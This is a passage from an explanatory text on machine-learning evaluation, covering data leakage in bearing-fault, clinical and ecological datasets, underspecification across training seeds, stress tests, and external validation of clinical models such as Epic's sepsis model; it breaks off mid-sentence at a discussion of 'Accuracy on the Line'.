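Switching from a random split to one that holds out bearings also leaves fewer bearings to train on, so the score might fall because the model is worse rather than because the test is harder. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, avoided this problem by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test data.

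Vieira and colleagues used Paderborn University's vibration recordings of 17 bearings: six healthy, six with inner-ring damage and five with outer-ring damage. The university had run each bearing under four combinations of speed, torque and load, and recorded it 20 times under each. For each of 20 splits, Vieira and colleagues set some bearings aside and trained a neural network on the others. For training, they used only three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 recordings per condition and the first three quarters of each recording. The data left out of training gave them several test sets for each network.

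They measured performance by macro AUROC. The network scores every one-second stretch of vibration for each type of fault. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen stretch with the fault scores higher than a randomly chosen stretch without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%, and the figure does not depend on how common faults are. Macro AUROC is the average of this figure over the fault types, here inner-ring and outer-ring damage.

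The researchers trained separate networks on the raw signal, its frequencies, and its envelope spectrum, which describes how the strength of the vibration rises and falls. Within each column of the table, the trained networks are the same in every row. The figures are means and standard deviations over the 20 splits, in per cent.

| Test data | Raw signal | Frequencies | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
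| Later parts of the training recordings | 98.56 ± 2.16 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.01 |
| New recordings of the same bearings, same conditions | 98.57 ± 2.15 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 99.99 ± 0.01 |
| Same bearings, unseen operating condition | 86.88 ± 14.55 | 92.27 ± 11.80 | 87.79 ± 18.50 |
| Unseen bearings | 54.25 ± 17.79 | 61.25 ± 17.96 | 76.98 ± 8.51 |

Networks with frequency inputs would have scored perfectly, with no spread, if tested only on new recordings of the bearings used in training. The same networks did only somewhat better than guessing on bearings that were not in the training data.

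#### Why the least valid test is the steadiest

Each of these bearings has the same state of health throughout the dataset, so a network that recognises the bearing can predict the label without having learned anything about damage. Recognising a bearing seen in training is evidently easy in every split, so every split gives a score of 100% and the scores do not vary. In general, if scores between 0 and 1 have mean m, their standard deviation (dividing by the number of runs) cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is zero when m is 1.

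To do well on unseen bearings, the network needs signs of damage that carry over from one bearing to another, and its score depends heavily on which bearings the split holds out. The test set in Vieira and colleagues' standard split of this dataset has two bearings of each kind, so one unusual bearing can change the score a great deal. The standard deviation of 18 points shows how unevenly the networks perform, and someone who chose the test with the smaller spread would lose this information.

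A large spread does not prove that a test is sound either. With envelope inputs, scores varied more on familiar bearings under an unseen condition (18.50 points) than on unseen bearings (8.51).

#### Why a new operating condition is not enough

Many engineers hold out an operating condition to make the test demanding. Changing the speed or load does change the vibrations, but the bearing is the same, and the vibrations retain enough of its individual characteristics for a network to recognise it. The drop from 100% to 92% shows that the change of condition made recognition harder, and the further drop to 61% shows how much the networks still depended on recognising the bearing.

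A second dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, gives a more extreme example. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on a single recording of one bearing for each of three fault types. Using the raw signal, these networks scored 100.00% ± 0.00 on the same bearings under other loads and 63.17% ± 10.84 on other bearings. In one network they examined, the internal features that most influenced its decisions responded similarly to all recordings of one bearing but inconsistently to different bearings with the same type of fault. The other bearings also had faults of a different size, so the drop reflects a change in fault size as well as a change of bearing.

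Holding out a condition would make sense if a factory planned to run familiar bearings at new speeds. Even then, the Paderborn data would be a poor test. The factory would be monitoring each bearing to detect when it goes from healthy to damaged, and none of these 17 bearings does so in the data.

The University of Ottawa's dataset does include that change. Each of its 20 bearings was recorded when healthy, with a weak fault and with a severe one. Recognising a bearing therefore doesn't show whether it is damaged, although it still gives some information about the type of fault. With frequency inputs, networks scored 90.21% ± 5.57 on unseen bearings. When the researchers replaced the severe-fault recordings in the test set with ones from the training bearings, the score rose to 94.15% ± 3.15. The increase probably understates the effect of the leak, because the rest of the test set still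 came from unseen bearings. Networks tested on later parts of the training recordings again scored 100.00% ± 0.00.

The Ottawa result shows that a strict split does not always produce a bad score, but not exactly why the networks did better there. The Ottawa dataset breaks the link between bearing and label, but it also has more variety, with 60 combinations of bearing and state of health against Paderborn's 17. In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues found that scores on unseen bearings rose when they trained on more bearings while keeping the total amount of training about the same.

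Networks can score higher than 61% on the Paderborn data, since those in these comparisons used fixed, untuned settings. With tuning, the best network reached 79.56% ± 13.07 over 100 splits. The team that created the dataset reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict split by bearing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result. This disagreement is about how well a model can do on new bearings, and it does not explain the gap between rows of the table because the networks in those rows are identical.

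#### A simulation with a known ceiling

To study the leak in data where the right answer is known, Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples per bearing and 51 features per sample. Three features indicate the fault, averaging 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. Each of the other 48 is unrelated to faults and identifies a single bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature.

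The best rule for a new bearing is to average the three fault features and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, which puts the threshold 1.3 standard deviations from each group's mean. Because the noise is normally distributed, the rule classifies 90.3% of new bearings correctly, and no model can beat that except by luck.

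Both models in the experiment beat it when the test samples came from bearings in the training set. The identity features are eight standard deviations above the noise, so they are much easier to learn than the fault. Logistic regression, which can use all 48 at once, appeared better than a small decision tree limited to three splits in a row. On new bearings, the tree did better once training included four or more bearings, so the leak would have led a developer to choose the worse model.

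In the Paderborn table, the best input also depends on what the test split holds out. The frequency inputs score highest on an unseen condition, at 92% against 88% for the envelope spectrum, but the envelope spectrum leads by almost 16 points on unseen bearings.

#### How researchers split bearing data in 2025

Vieira and colleagues also checked how 18 papers published in 2025 split their data. Eight used a random split, nine held out an operating condition (most often the load), and one did not describe its split. None reported holding out bearings. Seventeen papers reported results above 97%, and the other reported one above 94%. The sample is small, with ten papers drawn at random from one journal and eight added from elsewhere, but its results agree with earlier reviews. One of those reviews covered 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found only six with rigorous splits.

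### The same mistake with patients

Medical researchers had argued over this problem years earlier. Saeb and colleagues trained random forests on 10,299 short smartphone recordings of 30 people to recognise whether they were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs. When they shuffled the recordings before splitting them, the error was about 2%, and it hardly changed with the number of people or folds. When they kept each person's recordings on one side of the split, the error was 27% with two people. It fell to 9% with thirty people in two folds, and to about 7% when they trained on 29 people and tested on the thirtieth.

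The leak kept the 2% figure stable, because a model that has seen other recordings of a person gains little from seeing more people. That stability was therefore not evidence of robustness. In the grouped test, the error fell as the number of people grew, as expected of a model learning something general. In a separate simulation, the grouped estimate was much closer than the leaky one to the error on ten new subjects.

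They then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, 28 of which had shuffled individual records. Among the 47 papers that gave enough detail, the median error was 5.6% for those that shuffled records and 13.0% for those that split by person. The difference is in the expected direction, but the papers studied different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

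In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, objected that splitting by person can make the test too hard. If each person's data form a separate cluster, removing a person removes a whole cluster from training, and no model could be expected to predict it. Shuffling keeps the same mixture of clusters in the training and test sets. Little also pointed out that splitting by person does not remove other misleading cues, such as age when all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients.

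Saeb and colleagues replied that the difficulty is real because a diagnostic tool will be used on people whose clusters were not in the training data. They wrote that with shuffled records from a small group, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Their argument is stronger for diagnosis, while Little's reasoning fits a different task, predicting further records from the same people. It is still worth following Little's suggestion to try both splits and, if the scores differ, to find out what the model has learned about individuals.

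The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agreed that the intended use should determine the split, but also warned against testing on one case at a time and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. The distinction is now commonly taught. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a 2023 tutorial for health-care researchers, explains both kinds of split and warns about shuffling records.

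### When a strict split is too pessimistic

Ecologists have tested objections like Little's more thoroughly, because they can simulate a whole map and calculate its true error. Their dispute began with *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, in which Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used satellite, climate and terrain data to predict the weight of the trees in each square kilometre of forest in central Africa, with measurements from an inventory of 11.8 million trees. The squared correlation between predictions and measurements (R²) was 0.53 with ten random folds, but fell to 0.14 when they held out each of 44 geographical clusters in turn. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

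They also removed all training data within a chosen distance of each test point. R² fell to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and to almost zero beyond 100. A model given only the map coordinates did about as well as the full model, which suggests that the full model had mostly learned to recognise locations, much as the bearing networks had learned to recognise bearings.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that most maps are not made up of places far from any measurement. Holding out whole regions tests the model only on the hardest places, and often on environments absent from its training data. To measure the effect, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 samples of 500 points in each of three patterns, trained a model on each sample, and compared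 its estimated error with its actual error over the whole map.

Ordinary random folds gave nearly the right answer on average when the points were spread evenly or at random, but were too optimistic when the points were clustered. The spatial methods were too pessimistic in all three patterns, and on the clustered samples they were further off than the random folds. Wadoux and colleagues concluded that evaluators should choose test points at random from the entire area to be mapped. Some of these points will lie close to training data, which does no harm because parts of the mapped area do too. The equivalent for a factory would be to check the model's predictions on machines picked at random from those it will monitor. When an evaluator can do this, it is better than any split of old data.

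Collecting test data from the deployment site is often too expensive, or the site does not exist yet. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that the split should then be as hard as the intended use and no harder. The method they tested measures the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point, then chooses folds so that the distances between test points and training points have a similar distribution. The folds are almost random when the measurements cover the map evenly, but become large blocks when the measurements are clustered and the map has large gaps.

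They repeated the Amazon simulation with this method and added one scenario where the samples missed some areas and another where the model had to predict for a separate region. The matched folds gave reliable estimates whenever the samples came from the region being mapped, whether evenly spread or clustered. This largely settles the dispute over maps. Random folds are right for one pattern of use and spatial blocks for another, and most cases lie between the two.

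The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of familiar bearings and 80% of new ones, and a factory replaces a tenth of its bearings each year. At the end of the first year, the model's accuracy will be about 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%, which neither test alone would have given. A factory that installs the model on an entirely new line should expect accuracy nearer 80%. The test on familiar bearings must include some that went from healthy to damaged, or the 98% will mean very little.

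Strict splits can slightly underestimate performance for another reason. In a leave-one-site-out evaluation with three hospitals, each tested model is trained on two, whereas the final model can be trained on all three. The evaluation also produces only three results, however many patients each hospital treated, which is very few for judging how a fourth hospital might differ.

In the simulated move to a separate region, even spatial blocks and matched folds underestimated the error. The new region had environments missing from the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting both the predictions and the accuracy claim to places whose conditions resemble those in the training and test data.

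## Testing the same runs under changed conditions

Even the strictest split can hold out only patients, machines or months that the dataset contains. To learn how a model performs under other conditions, an evaluator has to test it on other data, either collected under those conditions or altered to imitate them. Researchers call this a stress test. It is most useful when the evaluator applies it to several runs of the same training procedure, because the runs may all perform well, all fail, or differ from one another.

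### Two failures behind the same test scores

Suppose a company uses data from an old factory to train a model that predicts which machines will fail at a new one. The data contain two useful cues. Strain on the cutting tool is a reliable cue, correct 97% of the time at both factories. Time of day is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in some conditions of use. The old factory happened to run its worn machines at night, so time of day is also correct 97% of the time there, but only 50% of the time at the new factory. For simplicity, suppose half of the machines fail, so guessing would also be correct 50% of the time.

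The table shows what ten runs would score, leaving evaluation noise aside.

| What the runs learned | Ordinary test, mean | Ordinary test, standard deviation | In use, mean | In use, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten follow the strain | 97% | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| All ten follow the time of day | 97% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Five follow each cue | 97% | 0 | 73.5% | 24.8 points |

The ordinary test gives the same result in every row. The middle row is a shared failure, an error that all runs make, so the spread between them does not show it. In the last row the procedure is underspecified, meaning it can produce many models that score alike in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

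More data from the old factory would not give the model a reason to prefer either cue. If the cues' mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 94% of machines and are almost always right when they do. On the other 6%, each is right half the time, so no way of combining them beats the 97% accuracy of either cue alone. Which cue the model relies on therefore depends on the seed or on which cue the training method learns more easily. If it depends on ease of learning, every seed may lead to the shortcut.

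D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the shortcut predicts the label better than the sound cues do. In their skin-cancer detection example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the photograph, so a model has to use the ink to get the best test score. Identically trained models should then all show the same defect. But a defect shared by all runs isn't necessarily structural, because they can all fail in the same way even when a sound cue predicts the label as well as the shortcut does, as in the middle row of the table.

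Underspecification can also occur outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. A disease with β = 1.25 per day and D = 1 day grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 per day and D = 10 days. Both fit early case counts equally well. But under the model's equations, about 2% of the population is infected at the peak of the first disease and about 36% at the peak of the second. In the simulation, the starting value given to the fitting program determined the forecast. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

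If some runs pass a stress test and others fail, the procedure can produce a good model, so the developer can select a run that passed and confirm the choice on fresh data from the same conditions. If all runs fail, trying more seeds wastes computing time, and the developer needs different data, inputs or training methods.

### How to run the comparison

D'Amour and colleagues used the same basic procedure for images, text and medical records. With small additions, it looks like this:

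1. Train a set of runs that differ only in the seed, keeping the data and the split fixed.
2. Score them on the ordinary test set and confirm that they are nearly equal. A run that is clearly worse there is simply a bad run.
3. Score the same runs on each stress test, and save every prediction.
4. Compare the means. A drop that all runs have in common is a shared failure.
5. Compare the spreads, and check whether any increase is larger than sampling noise would produce.
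6. Check whether the runs that did best on the ordinary test also did best on the stress test.

Five runs are too few for this purpose. If a tenth of all seeds lead to a different kind of model, five runs have a 59% chance of including none of them. The chance falls to 35% with ten runs and about 4% with thirty.

Varying the seed is only one way to look for alternative models. Even a method with no random steps, such as ridge regression, depends on arbitrary choices. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different set of genetic variants, with one drawn from every cluster of nearly interchangeable variants. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on "non-British" ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. An engineer could run a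 similar test by training models on different selections of sensors that carry almost the same information.

#### Choosing stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of evaluation. A stratified evaluation scores parts of the ordinary test set separately, such as each type of machine. A shifted evaluation uses data that differ in a specific way, such as readings from a hotter workshop. A contrastive evaluation changes one input at a time and checks the effect on the prediction. If an engineer changes only the time of day and the predicted risk jumps, the model is using time of day as a shortcut.

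The stress test has to include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the factory example, these are worn machines running by day and ones in good condition running by night.

#### Is the larger spread only noise?

Stress tests are often small, and scores vary more on small test sets. A permutation test shows how much spread to expect from noise. The evaluator makes a table with a row for each test case and a column for each run, and marks every prediction right or wrong. If the runs were equally good, chance would determine which run made which mistake. The evaluator therefore shuffles the marks within each row, which preserves the difficulty of each case, and recalculates the spread of the column scores. This is repeated several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a spread at least as large as the real one.

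For the ten factory runs that split evenly between the cues, a stress test on 200 machines would give a standard deviation of about 25 points. Shuffling would reduce it to about 2.6, so the difference between the runs is clearly real. Jordan's formula for the true variance between runs subtracts essentially the same baseline without shuffling. If the test cases come in groups, such as many recordings of one bearing, the evaluator should shuffle whole groups, because errors within a group are not independent.

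### Language and image models

The best-known demonstration is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On 9,815 ordinary test pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

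They then used a stress test to check for a suspected shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The table gives results for seven kinds of pair where the correct answer is "no". The example sentences are new but have the same structure as those in the test.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the pilot. | The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
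| The nurse behind the pilot saw the guard. | The guard saw the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The nurse was called by the pilot. | The nurse called the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The nurse heard the pilot left. | The nurse heard the pilot. | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| The pilots trained in the hangar slept. | The pilots trained in the hangar. | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Unless the nurse called, the pilot left. | The pilot left. | 0% | 3% | 0% |
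| The nurse slept, or the pilot left. | The pilot left. | 0% | 3% | 0% |

People usually cite the first row, in which subject and object swap places. Runs that looked the same on the ordinary test differed by up to 66 points on these pairs, which is underspecification. The last five rows show shared failures, in which all 100 runs got nearly every pair wrong, with a standard deviation of one point or less. An evaluator who looked only for large spreads would have missed these results, which were the worst in the study.

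The same runs scored 99% to 100% on passive sentences where "yes" was correct, because the models answered "yes" to nearly every passive sentence. A single score on equal numbers of both kinds of passive would have been about 50% with almost no spread, which might look like guessing. Scoring the two kinds separately distinguishes this shortcut from guessing.

The runs also shared errors on the ordinary test, where all 100 got the same 526 pairs wrong, about a third of a typical run's mistakes. Some of those pairs probably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world.

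McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good end points, and that the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one a run reaches. That fits the first two rows but does not explain why all runs failed on passives. There, the training data or the shared pretrained model seems to have led every run to the same failure. Starting every run from one pretrained model can hide variation too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times from scratch and found that the pretraining seed also affected how strongly the finished models associated occupations with gender.

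#### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using 50 seeds. They also trained 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, which had already learned from another 300 million images. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs artificially damaged at the highest strength, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

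| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, pixelation raised the standard deviation across runs from 0.1 to 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, noise would contribute less than 0.2 points, so it cannot explain the increase. The runs' ranking on the ordinary test did not reliably predict their ranking on the damaged images, so choosing the seed with the best ImageNet score would have helped little.

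These results are evidence of underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues argue, but most of the drop in accuracy was common to all runs. Mean accuracy fell by 56 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of the 50 seeds would be only about 5 points above the mean, at around 25%. BiT scored 55.5% on the same pixelated images, so they still contained the information needed to recognise the objects.

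On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 runs averaged only 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A permutation test gave p = 0.002, so the differences between runs were real, but they were too small for any user to notice. On ordinary ImageNet, the spread was about what random errors would produce (p = 0.20).

Two models with equal accuracy can also give different labels to many of the same photographs. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. An evaluator who saves every prediction can measure this disagreement even on new, unlabelled data. High disagreement is a warning, because two different labels for the same photograph cannot both be right, but runs can also agree and be wrong because they follow the same shortcut.

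#### A new camera and different skin types

The same team tested ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. AUROC varied more across the versions on the new camera than on the standard test set (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Two versions whose risk estimates were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed markedly in calibration on the new one.

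The p-value probably overstates the evidence. The new camera supplied only 287 cases, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, so sampling noise alone could make the spread up to 3.6 times as large. The test that D'Amour and colleagues used allows for uncertainty in each standard deviation but does not appear to subtract this extra noise. The calibration curves are better evidence that the networks had learned different things.

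D'Amour and colleagues ran a permutation test on ten networks that classify skin conditions. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured how much accuracy varied across runs in the resulting groups. Of the four skin types they report, only type IV, with 798 images, had accuracy that varied more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). In four independent comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

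### Newer evidence

Recent studies have found the same pattern in other kinds of model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the order of the data and the starting weights separately. Neither affected in-distribution accuracy, but in the most extreme cases either one could shift accuracy under changed conditions by more than 90 percentage points.

#### Speech recognition

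*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports adapting a speech-recognition model six times, each with a different seed, on 460 hours of clean recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice.

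Common Voice is also harder, and harder tests usually produce larger differences between runs. To allow for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the mean error rate. The result was 1.1% on the easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on the harder LibriSpeech recordings and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to the change of data.

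They also checked for noise by enlarging a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured the ratio of the highest accent-group error rate to the lowest. The confidence interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Sampling noise would have shrunk with the larger test set, so the differences between seeds were real.

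On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual 95% interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence on most, but not all, of the fairness measures. Because the amount and variety of speech increased together, the study could not separate their effects.

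#### Probes that estimate uncertainty

A probe is a small model that reads a language model's internal activations, here to predict whether the language model's answer is reliable. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and measuring the quality of the rest. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is the best possible score.

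Training was repeated with five seeds for two of these probes. The table gives means and standard deviations on a set of science questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model.

| Probe reads | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained only on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Top layer | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

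The standard deviation of the middle-layer probe's scores more than tripled after the shift, from 0.03 to 0.10, so the seed mattered more. The mean also fell by more than half. All five runs got worse, because with a standard deviation of 0.10 none can have scored above about 0.48 on the different tasks, whereas every run must have scored at least 0.55 in-distribution.

The two probes had the same spread and similar means in-distribution, so neither measure indicated that one would fall to chance level under changed conditions. The result from a single seed could also have been misleading. One seed of the top-layer probe trained on different tasks scored −0.33, which suggests a probe that is reliably wrong, but the average over five seeds was close to zero.

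Instead of training a probe, developers can use the probability that the language model assigns to its answer. This method averaged 0.57 over three question-answering datasets. The middle-layer probe scored 0.63 in-distribution but 0.35 when trained on different tasks, so it did better than the model's probability only in-distribution.

#### Certified robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how often a verification program could prove that no small change to an image's pixels would alter a network's answer. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For one size of pixel change, the program could prove that the answer would stay the same for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. In a second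 set of networks, which detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share of images with such a proof.

The study's design partly explains the contrast. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, 99.4% for the digits and 84% for the frost, which kept accuracy nearly equal across networks. They also tested each network on only 100 images, few enough for noise to produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points.

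The digit result is far above that level. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. The Mars result is weaker, because at five of the six sizes of pixel change, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than noise could explain, and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31.

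The program had only five minutes to find each proof, so a small change might not alter the network's classification of an uncertified image. Tiny pixel changes are also only some of the changes that occur in deployment. Still, the study shows that networks chosen to have nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in another property that a safety engineer might care about.

### Clinical models in other trials and hospitals

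Stress tests built by researchers may be harsher or milder than real use. Medical studies can provide more direct evidence by testing a model developed in one place on patients from another.

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict whether a patient's schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. They applied penalised regression to 217 variables and ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times within each trial. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%.

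| Patients in the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients in the same trial, repeated cross-validation | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

Averaging over 100 fits per trial reduced the effect of lucky splits, but the result did not hold in other trials. The 60% was already modest, and it may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose among 400 settings. The pattern was similar for random forests and other definitions of recovery.

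Chekroud and colleagues suggest several reasons, including differences between the patients and missing information about their social circumstances. Another, which applies to any cross-validation within a single site, is that all patients in a trial share the same recruitment rules and treatment protocol, so a model trained on that trial cannot learn how these affect the outcome. Adding three more trials to the training data did not help, though four trials give a model few examples of how trials differ.

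#### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that it had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, and calls this substantially worse than the developer's figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests.

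Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can therefore stay accurate on the label it was trained to predict and still not tell doctors what they need to know.

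The model may also have relied on a shortcut. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list its use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for its poor performance. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input can improve the model's evaluation score without warning doctors any earlier. Varying the seed would not have exposed the problem, because the first version was a penalised logistic regression, which barely depends on the seed.

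Epic's second version drops that approach and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement on the first version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. These results roughly match Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

One site's result would have been a poor predictor of another's. The 95% interval for the AUROC at each site was only about ±0.01, but the best and worst sites differed by 0.10. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many more cases than it expected, or raised many more alarms.

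### How far a small spread should change a belief

A small spread across runs would be strong evidence that a model will perform well in deployment only if models that fail in deployment rarely had a small spread. The examples above suggest that many of them do, but we cannot tell how many from these examples because researchers tend to publish the striking cases. The calculation below therefore uses illustrative numbers.

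Suppose that 90% of models that will work in deployment have a small spread on ordinary tests, and so do 80% of models that will fail. Before seeing any results, an evaluator gives the model a 50% chance of working. Bayes' rule gives

P(works | small spread) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The evidence raises the evaluator's belief by three percentage points, because it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates, 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. In the two-cue example both rates are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and a small spread on the ordinary test does not change the evaluator's belief.

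The next table compares this with two other findings, again with invented rates and a starting belief of 50%.

| Finding | Share of working models that show it | Share of failing models that show it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spread on ordinary tests | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Large spread on ordinary tests | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| All runs score well on a stress test that resembles deployment | 80% | 10% | 89% |

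With these rates, a large spread is more informative than a small one. Passing the stress test is much stronger evidence, because a model that would fail in deployment seldom passes it. This holds only to the extent that the test resembles deployment. If the real change were a new camera, a test on pixelated images would not justify the 10% in the third column.

Running more seeds does not multiply the evidence that a model will generalise. A hundred runs show more reliably than five that the spread is small, but if 80% of failing models also have a small spread, even knowing its exact size leaves the likelihood ratio at about 1.125. An engineer who knows that the new production line has the same machines, sensors and jobs might reasonably start with an 80% probability that the model will generalise, and a small spread would raise that to 82%.

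## Judging whether ordinary test scores predict performance under changed conditions

The spread of scores across runs is weak evidence of how a model will perform in deployment, but the average may be better evidence. When researchers compare many different models, those with the highest accuracy on ordinary test data often also have the highest accuracy on data from elsewhere. If this always held, a higher average over repeated runs would at least be a good reason to prefer one model to another.

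### Why many researchers trust ordinary scores

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data similar to its training data against its accuracy on a shifted test set. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line.

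The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages would eventually run off the chart. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for this conversion, the fitted line is

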